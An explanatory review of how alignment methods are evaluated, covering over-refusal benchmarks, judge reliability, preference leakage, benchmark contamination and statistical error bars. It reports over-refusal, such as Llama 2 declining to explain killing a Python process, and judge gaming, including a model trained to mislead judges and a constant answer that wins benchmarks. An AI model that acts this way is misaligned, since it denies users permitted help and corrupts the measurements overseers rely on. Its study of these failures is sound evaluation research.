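
Over-refusal tests use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a model passes if it answers them. XSTest, for example, matches safe prompts with unsafe prompts of similar form. One safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, report that Llama 2 refused on the grounds that it could not help to harm any living being, "including a Python process".

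The judge in *Safety Mid-Training* counts a response to an XSTest prompt as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and withholds the content. A model that replied to everything with friendly generalities would probably pass both this test and a test for harmful responses, since it would never explicitly refuse and its answers would be too vague to help a criminal. Researchers therefore also need to measure answer quality, which they can do with ordinary judged benchmarks.

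| Test | What counts as a pass | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| HH test pairs | The model ranks the preferred answer higher | Crowdworkers, through their labels |
| Safe RLHF comparisons | The answer wins on helpfulness or, separately, on harmlessness | GPT-4 or human raters |
| Safe RLHF safety label | The answer poses no risk in any of 14 categories | Crowdworkers or a cost model |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | The model gives no usable harmful help | A classifier or a judge |
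| Harmless lookalikes (XSTest) | The model answers the request | A classifier or a judge |

Most of these tests consist of single messages, which Dai and colleagues list as a limitation of their own work. In a longer conversation, a user could ask for a dangerous plan in parts that each look harmless, and a single-message test can't measure whether the model would notice.

Safety scores on plain requests can also overstate how well a model handles attacks. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and on GCG, an automated attack that adds optimized strings of characters to a request. One model trained with SafeDPO scored 72.2% for safety on StrongREJECT but 46.7% under GCG. The paper's own method, B-DPO, scored 81.8% under GCG.

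### Judges agree more about refusals than about harm

Al Hasan and Biswas had two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, classify the responses of 21 open models on four safety benchmarks. The models' over-refusal rates under the two judges correlated at 0.990, but their rates of compliance with harmful prompts correlated at only 0.356. Many of the compliance rates are close to zero, which leaves little variation to correlate, but the judges also differed in substance. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.11% of the harmful prompts according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other.

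The Llama and Qwen judges disagreed mostly about answers that mixed a warning with partial help. One researcher checked 50 disagreements by hand and reports agreeing with the Llama judge in 47 and with the Qwen judge in 41. The two numbers can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, so this check doesn't show which judge is better.

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) found the same pattern with specialized classifiers. On 3,498 responses to harmless requests, three classifiers agreed with the paper's main refusal detector 94% to 95% of the time. On 467 responses to harmful requests, they agreed with its main compliance judge only 85% to 91% of the time, and HarmBench's own classifier agreed least often. The choice of judge did not change the paper's conclusion about its own method, whose compliance rate was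 between 1.96% and 2.82% with every judge. But it could easily change the ranking of two competing methods whose rates differed by less than a percentage point.

The reliability of a judge's scores also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognize explicit content such as violence fairly well but are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A test with many violent requests will therefore give more reliable scores than one about bad investment advice, though an assistant may get requests about investments more often.

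Averages can also hide which groups the errors affect most. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Airavata, an Indian model, complied with 4.2% of the harmful prompts overall but 9.0% of those that targeted people with mental disabilities.

### Why one number isn't enough

Attack success rate and over-refusal rate are meaningful only together, because a model can get a perfect 0% on the first by refusing everything and a perfect 0% on the second by answering everything.

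Suppose three alignment methods produce models with the invented error rates below. One way to combine the rates is a weighted penalty:

penalty = w × harmful requests fulfilled + (1 − w) × harmless requests refused

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused | Penalty, w = 0.5 | Penalty, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4% | 20% | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Method B | 12% | 5% | 8.5 | 10.6 |
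| Method C | 14% | 9% | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 50.0 | 20.0 |

Method B has lower error rates than method C on both axes, so it is better at any weight. The ranking of A and B depends on w. B is better at equal weights, A is better at w = 0.8, and they tie at about w = 0.65, where fulfilling a harmful request counts as almost twice as bad as refusing a harmless one.

The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model dominates. In this example it includes A and B, but also the useless model that refuses everything, since no other model has an attack success rate as low as 0%. Being on the frontier therefore doesn't prove that a model is good. With enough weight on harm, the model that refuses everything would even rank first. It beats A once fulfilling a harmful request counts as more than 20 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

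A sensible weight depends on how bad each error is and how often each kind of request occurs. The benchmarks can't measure either of these. Safe RLHF avoids choosing a weight by setting a limit on harm and maximizing helpfulness within it, but the limit is also a value judgment. Of the three methods, A would be the best if the limit were 5% of harmful requests fulfilled, but B would be the best if it were 15%.

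Papers sometimes choose how to weight helpfulness against harmlessness without discussing the choice. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* gives each method an overall score by averaging its results on four general benchmarks and four safety benchmarks equally, so a point lost on a general benchmark cancels a point gained on a safety benchmark. This weighting may be reasonable, but a reader who disagrees with it needs the eight separate scores.

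Results from real models show why both rates are necessary. Al Hasan and Biswas measured them on OR-Bench, which has a large set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and a smaller set of harmful prompts.

| Model | Harmful prompts fulfilled | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.00% | 0.17% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.79% | 0.04% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
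| Airavata 7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of complying with harmful ones had a correlation of −0.03, so knowing one rate is almost no help in predicting the other. Airavata refused two fifths of the harmless prompts and still complied with more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 32B matched or beat every other model in the table except Mistral on both error rates.

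A trade-off could still exist within one training method without showing up in this comparison, because the 21 models differ in size, data and developer, and a better model can be better at both tasks.

Refusal rates and model rankings also depend on the test. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama 3 8B refused only 4.2% of the safe prompts on XSTest, but they appear to have divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe ones, which would make the correct figure 7.6%. Teuken 7B refused far fewer harmless prompts than Llama 3 8B on OR-Bench but more on XSTest.

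### Alignment methods compared on both axes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares four methods by their win rates against the fine-tuned model they started from, measured separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. PPO was trained for reward alone, while the other three methods also had a safety signal.

| Method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
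|---|---|---|
| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| PPO | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| PbCRL, the paper's own method | 80.7% | 82.1% |

Each method does better than the one above it on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the ranking is the same however the two are weighted. RLSF has the weakest result because it was designed for physical control tasks, not for language models. PbCRL leads Safe RLHF by only 1.3 points in helpfulness, which may be noise, but its lead in harmlessness is larger.

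Other comparisons found trade-offs. Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned base models from eight families, then trained each with DPO, IPO, SafeDPO and their own method, Suan, on the same preference dataset. They measured attack success on four sets of harmful requests, over-refusal on XSTest and OR-Bench, and answer quality on judged benchmarks including AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. DPO and SafeDPO made the models much safer, but also made them refuse more harmless requests and write worse answers. IPO caused little over-refusal and kept quality high, but barely improved safety. Suan made the models almost as safe as DPO did, without the extra refusals or worse answers.

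IPO had better quality scores than DPO, but attacks succeeded against it more often, so a researcher using only one of these measures would have preferred a different method depending on the measure. Suan's advantage is less certain than this trade-off between the older methods, because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's settings through experiments but used the published defaults for the methods they compared it with.

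Models can also over-refuse questions that have nothing to do with harm. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) counted refusals on TruthfulQA, a set of ordinary factual questions. The baselines trained with RLHF refused more of them than the paper's method did. The paper suggests that these models learned to collect reward for harmlessness by being overly cautious.

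### Comparing curves instead of points

Most methods have a setting that shifts the balance between the two goals, so a single point on a trade-off plot represents only one version of a method. Dai and colleagues showed this by training models with a fixed weight ν on the cost:

combined reward = reward − ν × cost

"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" compares its method with seven models, each trained with a different fixed weight on safety (ν), from 0.01 to 100. High weights made the model safer but less helpful, and low weights did the opposite. The seven models form a curve, and Safe RLHF was above it, with higher win rates on both goals than the models with weights of 1 and 2. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with one fixed weight, because choosing another point on the same curve can't explain Safe RLHF's advantage.

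*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) compared full trade-off curves between helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails by training each method with five weights on helpfulness, from 0.2 to 0.8. Its method, RACO, had a better trade-off overall on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. But on two of the models, its lead over some other methods shrank when the weight on helpfulness was small. Reporting only one weight could have made the lead look larger or smaller.

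Making a model less helpful doesn't always make it safer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, varied the safety penalty in their method from 5 to 50 on a small Qwen model. Low penalties left the model helpful but only slightly safer, and a penalty of 30 gave the best balance. From 40 upward, the model became less helpful without becoming any safer. A competing method tested at such a setting would score badly on both helpfulness and safety, even if the method were sound.

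Nguyen and colleagues also report that BSO had a better trade-off than supervised fine-tuning, Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and SACPO on both models they tested. The scores come from a reward model and a cost model that the Safe RLHF project published, so the false alarms described above could affect this comparison too.

### Does the trade-off come from the method or the data?

If a method makes a model safer but less helpful, the cause may be the training formula or training pairs that reward the wrong thing. In data like the Safe RLHF set, the more helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the harmful one, so a model trained on those helpfulness labels will learn to give harmful answers whatever formula it uses.

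Before training, SafeDPO and BSO swap the labels in a pair if the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, and drop the pair if both are unsafe. When they are compared with plain DPO trained on helpfulness labels, the methods start from the same dataset but learn from different pairs, so any gain in safety could come from the swapped labels instead of the new formula. Training plain DPO on the swapped pairs as well would control for this.

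A lack of training examples that are both safe and helpful doesn't explain every trade-off between the two goals. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used DPO to train agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Across all its training set-ups, safety fell as helpfulness rose, and the results lay close to a single line (R² = 0.77, or a correlation of about −0.88). Training for both goals at once only moved the agents to another point on that line. Yet the training data included behavior that scored well on both, such as gathering information and offering the user clear options before acting. The trade-off therefore more likely came from how DPO used these examples, though the study can't rule out some other property of the preference pairs.

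Other results suggest that helpfulness and harmlessness can support each other. In the comparison of four methods above, PPO had a harmlessness win rate of 60.7% although it was trained only for reward, and the paper concludes that the two goals are positively correlated in language models. *BeaverTails*, however, found no significant correlation between an answer's reward and its safety label. These findings need not conflict, because the prompts differ. A clearer and more careful answer to an ordinary question is often safer too, while a dangerous request forces the model to choose between the two goals. The size of a measured trade-off therefore depends partly on how many dangerous requests the test contains.

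The same training data can also appear to harm helpfulness on one benchmark and improve it on another, depending on how each benchmark defines helpfulness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) trained separate reward models on helpful pairs, on harmless pairs and on a mixture. The helpful-only models did best on standard tests of helpfulness. But the harmless-only models beat them on harder tests of factual accuracy and precise instruction following, which penalize answers that merely look helpful.

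## Can a method score higher by fitting the judge?

A strong language model can label preference pairs more cheaply than people can. If the same model or a closely related one later serves as the benchmark's judge, a model trained on those labels has already learned which kinds of response the judge rates highly.

UltraFeedback, a dataset that many papers on preference optimization use, contains answers from various models with ratings by GPT-4. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) trained the Tulu 2 models with DPO on UltraFeedback, then evaluated them on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge. Suppose GPT-4 rates answers higher when they end with a short summary, and people don't care either way. Answers with summaries then more often become the preferred answer in a training pair, so DPO makes the model write more summaries. This raises its win rate with the GPT-4 judge, although people would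 like the new answers no better than the old ones.

Training on GPT-4's ratings can teach a model GPT-4's own preferences, but it can also bring real improvements, because the ratings partly reflect things people want, such as complete and correct answers. Both effects can raise the score from a GPT-4 judge. Using an unrelated judge or human raters can help separate them. If a method gains 10 points with the GPT-4 judge but only 6 with human raters, about 4 points are probably specific to GPT-4. Tests with checkable answers show whether the model has become more accurate, though they don't measure improvements in tone or clarity.

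### Students judged by their teachers

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge favors models trained on its own output. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. These "student" models answered the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 prompts, and the three teacher models compared the students' answers in pairs.

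On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons. Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%. The preference leakage score expresses this disagreement relative to each student's average win rate under the two judges:

leakage score = average over both students of (win rate from own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

GPT-4o's student averaged 45.95% across the two judges, and GPT-4o's own score for it was 19.9% above that average. Gemini's student got 63.2% from Gemini and 44.9% from GPT-4o, so Gemini's score was 16.9% above the student's average. The leakage score is the mean of these two excesses, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the leakage score is close to the gap between the judges in percentage points, which is 18.3 here.

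The table shows the average leakage scores over both benchmarks.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |
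| Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The effect is large for four pairs of teachers and about zero for the other two. A score near zero doesn't prove that the judges were fair, because it measures only how much they disagree. If GPT-4o and Llama rewarded the same features and people didn't, the score would still be zero.

### How close does the relationship have to be?

Li, Sun and colleagues then varied the relationship between the model that wrote the training answers and the judge. They used only Mistral models as students and only the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, which had shown the strongest effect, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for a typical pair.

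| Relationship between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The generator was itself trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The generator was itself trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

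The judge's preferences remained almost intact after passing through an intermediate model, so showing that the judge didn't write the training data itself doesn't rule out leakage. The low score for the older series is harder to interpret, because GPT-3.5 Turbo barely distinguished between answers in the tests by Xu and colleagues, and a judge that chooses nearly at random can't favor any model very much.

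The DPO result is the most relevant to papers on alignment methods. In this experiment the large models only chose the better of two answers, much as GPT-4 rates answers in UltraFeedback, and did not write answers for the student to imitate. The leakage score averaged 5.2% (7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2). Labels therefore seem to pass on much less of a judge's taste than written answers do.

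Even 5% could matter when methods differ by one or two points. But if a paper trains every method on the same labels, all of them benefit, and the comparison is biased only if one method picks up the judge's preferences more than another. The study did not compare preference optimization methods, so it can't show how large that difference is. The bias is a more obvious problem when one model was trained on GPT-4's labels and the other on human labels.

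### What the judge responds to

When Li, Sun and colleagues tested whether the judges could identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing, so their preference for those answers didn't depend on identifying them. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was 82.4% accurate, so the answers did carry recognizable traces of the teachers.

Some of those traces were stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had almost the same effect. For Llama and Gemini, the score fell only from 18.8% to about 14.5% with either change. Rewriting may also have blurred differences in quality, so the share of leakage due to style is uncertain.

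The researchers also checked GPT-4's verdicts against human labels on comparisons that involved related models such as Vicuna and Alpaca. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring the related model was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the rival. Telling the judge to be impartial didn't help. A correction based on similar human-labeled comparisons reduced the difference to 7.3 points, but it requires the human labels that an automated benchmark is supposed to replace. The test also had no unrelated judge, so some of the 17.8 points may come from biases that have nothing to do with training data.

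### Evidence from 2026

*Who Judges Matters* tested a related effect, in which judges favor models from their own family even when they were not deliberately trained on shared data. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from all four, and no model judged its own answers. The study compared how the same model fared with different judges, to avoid mistaking a strong model for a favored one. A judge from the same family raised a model's support by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, 6.7 on average. The average increase is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbors in the AlpacaEval 2 top ten that the paper used for scale.

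Judges also tended to prefer text that was more predictable to them, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Fine-tuning on a judge's answers should make a student's text more predictable to that judge, so this tendency may also contribute to preference leakage.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, came closer to testing the effect of training data. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write coaching conversations for dental hygiene students, then fine-tuned two small models on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. If a Claude judge favors models trained on Claude's writing, it should favor them more as the amount of training data grows. None of the five judges met the study's criterion for such a bias. But even the smallest training set may have taught the models Claude's style, in which case more data would change little. The study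 also used ratings on narrow criteria in one specialist field, so it is weak evidence against leakage in general benchmarks.

Judges also differ in whether they favor models from their own family. In *UXBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, while Claude Opus 4.7 rated models from its family lower than other judges did.

*CoEval* (2026) deals with this by excluding judges from the same vendor as the tested model. In the UltraFeedback case, that rule would still allow a GPT judge, because a Llama model trained on GPT-4's ratings comes from Meta. Excluding judges related to the model that labeled the training data would fix this, provided the paper names that model.

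### Would an unrelated judge notice?

Some mistakes fool judges from several families, so even a judge unrelated to the model may overrate it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used DPO to train Qwen3 models on school math problems. Each model decided which of its own answers were correct, without seeing the solutions. The 4-billion-parameter model went from accepting 72% of its answers to accepting 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

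Judges that played no part in the training also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers after it. The share rose from 48% to 57% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 76% to 92% for Gemma 3 12B. When Zhou used the known solutions to choose the preferred answers, the judge's scores did not become inflated, so the inflation came from the labels, not from DPO.

Zhou deliberately kept the model from reasoning step by step, which made most of its answers wrong. With reasoning allowed, the model started at 84% accuracy, so it had fewer wrong answers that training could make convincing, and the gap between judged and true accuracy after training was only about 9 points.

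The same problem can affect a benchmark that papers use. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning against a small judge. The model reached a win rate of about 90% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, above much stronger models, by learning to mislead judges instead of writing well. The small judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4.1 judged the benchmark. Both are OpenAI models, so the result doesn't show whether a judge from another company would also have given the model high scores.

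Scores on tests with checkable answers are harder to inflate this way. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports results showing how useful such tests are alongside a judged score.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.2 | 80.6 | 71.2 |
| Magpie 8B | 49.0 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B before DPO | 12.4 | 72.8 | 65.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 33.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |

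Magpie has by far the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate in the table, but it scored less than half as much as Llama on IFEval and did worse on MMLU. People may like its answers too, but its win rate doesn't show that it follows instructions precisely. Tulu 3 improved on all three tests after DPO, so its higher win rate is unlikely to come only from fitting the judge.

### Tuning on the public prompts

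A method can also fit a benchmark without learning from the judge's labels. The prompts of MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are public and a run is cheap, so researchers can score many checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and report the best one. If ten checkpoints are equally good and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Repeated selection also favors checkpoints with traits that this particular judge happens to prefer.

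*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote a model's instructions to include the judge's favored vocabulary. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% without any real improvement. In the same paper, a judge prompt tuned on a small set carried over poorly. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

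*Tulu 3* guards against this by dividing its tests into two groups. The developers used the first, which includes AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, to make decisions during training, and kept the second for the final models. The second includes HREF, another judged test of instruction following, and a version of IFEval with different constraints. A gain that appears only in the first group probably comes from tuning. Readers can't make this check when a methods paper chooses its settings on AlpacaEval 2 and then reports AlpacaEval 2 results.

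### When training data overlaps with the test

Test prompts can enter training data by accident. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers may collect the prompts from public web pages, or users may type benchmark questions into a chatbot whose conversations later become training data. UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA, so *Camels in a Changing Climate* left out TruthfulQA results for models trained on UltraFeedback.

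A judge that runs on a company's servers creates another route to a higher score, because every evaluation sends the test prompts to that company. *HREF* (2024) avoids this with a judge and baseline that researchers can run on their own computers. It also notes that WildBench keeps its test set private.

Developers usually search for overlap by comparing short runs of words. *Tulu 3* counts a test prompt as overlapping if more than half of its tokens belong to eight-token sequences that also occur in a single training prompt. It treats a dataset as contaminated if more than 2% of the prompts in any test overlap, so a dataset could contain 16 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and still pass.

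Direct copying of benchmark prompts into training data can be avoided. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) checked 12,999 training prompts against five benchmarks and removed 27, none of which matched Arena-Hard v2.0.

But a search for shared wording can't detect training prompts that merely resemble the test. Tulu 3's developers generated about 30,000 instructions using IFEval's own 25 types of constraint. When they left out these and their other synthetic prompts, the fine-tuned 8B model's IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Training on similar prompts explains part of Tulu 3's strength on IFEval, and is why the developers kept a version of IFEval with different constraints for the final test.

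*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a similar effect in a fine-tuning experiment, where training on Chatbot Arena data raised a model's Arena-Hard win rate. A training mix with 30% Chatbot Arena data produced almost three quarters of the gain that a 70% mix did, while MMLU scores did not improve. Also, 7.3% of the Chatbot Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

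Training on the kinds of requests people actually make is sensible and may produce a model that serves them better. The problem arises when a paper credits the gain to a new training objective, but the methods it is compared with were trained on different prompts.

### A fixed answer with top scores

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could reach top scores on all three main benchmarks by answering every question in a benchmark with the same unrelated text. Using a different text for each benchmark, the model got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

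A high score alone therefore doesn't prove that a model gives good answers. The researchers built the texts to deceive the judge, so the result doesn't suggest that ordinary methods papers cheat. When a paper publishes its model's answers, readers can easily catch this kind of cheating because the answers are all the same. Zheng, Pang and colleagues warn that a cheater could use a language model to produce answers that are harder to spot.

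## How large must a difference in scores be?

SimPO led DPO by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 points on Arena-Hard. Even if neither model had adapted to the judge's preferences, part of such a lead could be luck, because another set of equally good prompts would have produced different scores. Results also vary between training runs, but measurement error is large enough to matter even when comparing the same two trained models.

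### The standard error of a win rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's prompts as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible prompts. The average score on the sample is an estimate of the average over the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical distance between the two.

Suppose each verdict is a win (1) or a loss (0), and the model would win a share p of the whole pool. A single verdict then has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging n independent verdicts divides the variance by n:

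standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.76 points for AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 2.24 points for Arena-Hard's 500. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or ±3.5 points for AlpacaEval and ±4.4 for Arena-Hard. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many prompts.

AlpacaEval 2 averages the judge's probabilities instead of wins and losses, so the general formula applies:

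standard error = √(variance of the scores / n)

For a given average, scores between 0 and 1 vary most when they are all exactly 0 or 1. If the judge gave the model a 0.9 probability on half the prompts and 0.1 on the rest, the standard deviation would be 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the interval would shrink from ±3.5 points to ±2.8. With probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would be ±2.0. A very confident judge gives probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the interval hardly narrows. Miller points out that Llama 3's developers also used the yes-or-no formula for fractional scores, which tends to make intervals too wide.

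### Why two methods need a paired comparison

Two methods usually answer the same prompts and do well or badly on many of the same ones. Luck in the choice of prompts then affects both scores in the same direction and partly cancels out of the difference. With r as the correlation between the two models' results across prompts:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

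For win rates of 45% and 50% on 805 prompts, the interval on the difference is ±4.9 points if the results are uncorrelated, which the 5-point gap barely exceeds. If the results correlate at 0.5, the interval narrows to ±3.5 points and the gap exceeds it comfortably.

At a correlation of 0.5, both models win on about 281 prompts and both lose on 322, so these 603 prompts don't favor either model. The better model alone wins on 121 prompts and the other alone on 81. If the models were equally good, each would be expected to win 101 of those 202 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 121 is nearly three standard deviations above that.

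A correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores is a reasonable first guess. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's score, as a correlation of 0.5 implies. The interval on a difference is then about as wide as that on a single score. Wang expects smaller errors for closely related models, such as two trained from the same starting point. But Wang's examples come from tests with checkable answers, including SWE-bench Verified and MATH500, and win rates against a baseline may correlate differently.

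SimPO's 4.4-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is significant by the yes-or-no formula if the two models' results correlate at more than about 0.17, which seems likely for two versions of the same Llama 3 model. The 1.2-point lead on Arena-Hard would be significant only if the correlation were above about 0.96. Both calculations are rough, because they ignore the uncertainty that length control adds and the extra weight that Arena-Hard gives to strong verdicts. Readers can't calculate the correlation without the results for each prompt, so Miller recommends that authors publish the paired differences with their standard errors and correlations.

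Separability, which checks whether two models' separate intervals overlap, misses differences that a paired comparison would detect. Two intervals of ±3.5 points, for example, overlap until the scores are 7 points apart.

### The same calculation for MT-Bench

MT-Bench produces 160 grades, two for each of its 80 questions. The two grades for a question are not independent, because they come from the same conversation. Suppose a model's average grade per question has a standard deviation of 2 points across the 80 questions. The standard error of its overall score is then 2 / √80, or 0.22, and the 95% confidence interval is ±0.44. Treating all 160 grades as independent could understate the interval's width by up to 29%.

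On these assumptions, the 0.1-point gap between the original Llama 3 model (8.1) and its DPO and SimPO versions (8.0) is far too small to distinguish from chance. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the benchmark would need about 1,500 questions for a gap of this size to be statistically significant.

The table applies the same reasoning to all three benchmarks, using yes-or-no verdicts near 50% for the first two. The last column gives the true gap that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 standard errors.

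| Benchmark | Interval on one score | Interval on a difference, no correlation | Interval on a difference, correlation 0.5 | Detectable gap, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, 805 prompts | ±3.5 | ±4.9 | ±3.5 | 4.9 |
| Arena-Hard, 500 prompts | ±4.4 | ±6.2 | ±4.4 | 6.3 |
| MT-Bench, 80 questions | ±0.44 | ±0.62 | ±0.44 | 0.63 |

A study that looked for a true gap of 2 points in win rate would need about 4,900 prompts for the same 80% chance.

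Papers often compare a new method with several others, which makes a false positive more likely. With five independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 23%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) offers a software package, evalstats, that widens the intervals to allow for this. It does not use the Bonferroni correction, which is stricter than necessary when all the comparisons share the same prompts.

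### What the bootstrap leaves out

Some scores are too complicated for a simple formula to give their uncertainty. The length-controlled win rate, for example, comes from a regression, and Arena-Hard's score comes from a weighted Bradley-Terry model. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by simulation. For AlpacaEval, a program draws 805 prompts at random from the original 805, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. It does this many times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. To compare two models, it has to use the same draws for both.

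Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many prompts. Arawjo warns against using it on benchmarks with fewer than 100 items, such as MT-Bench, because bootstrap intervals were often wrong in simulations of that size. The number of resampling rounds also matters. Li and colleagues used 100 for Arena-Hard, so each end of an interval depends on the two or three most extreme results at that end.

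The program also has to resample whole prompts. Arena-Hard's 1,000 judgments would give an interval of ±3.1 points if they were independent, but it should be ±4.4 if the two verdicts on each prompt always agreed. Usami and colleagues never count repeated calls or reversed orders as independent observations. Li and colleagues describe resampling the comparisons, and if that means single judgments, their intervals are too narrow. The error can be much larger when more items belong together. Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

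A bootstrap over prompts includes the randomness in each sampled answer only as part of the total spread, so it can't show how much narrower the interval would be if the models answered each prompt several times. In one of Miller's examples, with right-or-wrong scores and prompts of evenly spread difficulty, averaging two answers per prompt cuts the variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts.

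Averaging several answers per question can help more in paired comparisons. Wang found that answer sampling usually added more noise to these comparisons than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest significant difference between typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4. For AlpacaEval 2, four answers per prompt would raise the judging cost from about $10 to $40, which is cheap compared with training a model.

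Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature so that a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. This may take less computation than averaging several answers to each question, but it changes the model's behavior and can increase the variance between questions, which such averaging can't remove. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0, which triples the variance between questions.

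Some papers instead run the whole benchmark several times and report the spread of the scores. This spread includes variation from sampling the answers but not from the choice of prompts. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each model gives the same answers on every run. The spread across runs is zero, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each score has a standard deviation of about 5 across question sets.

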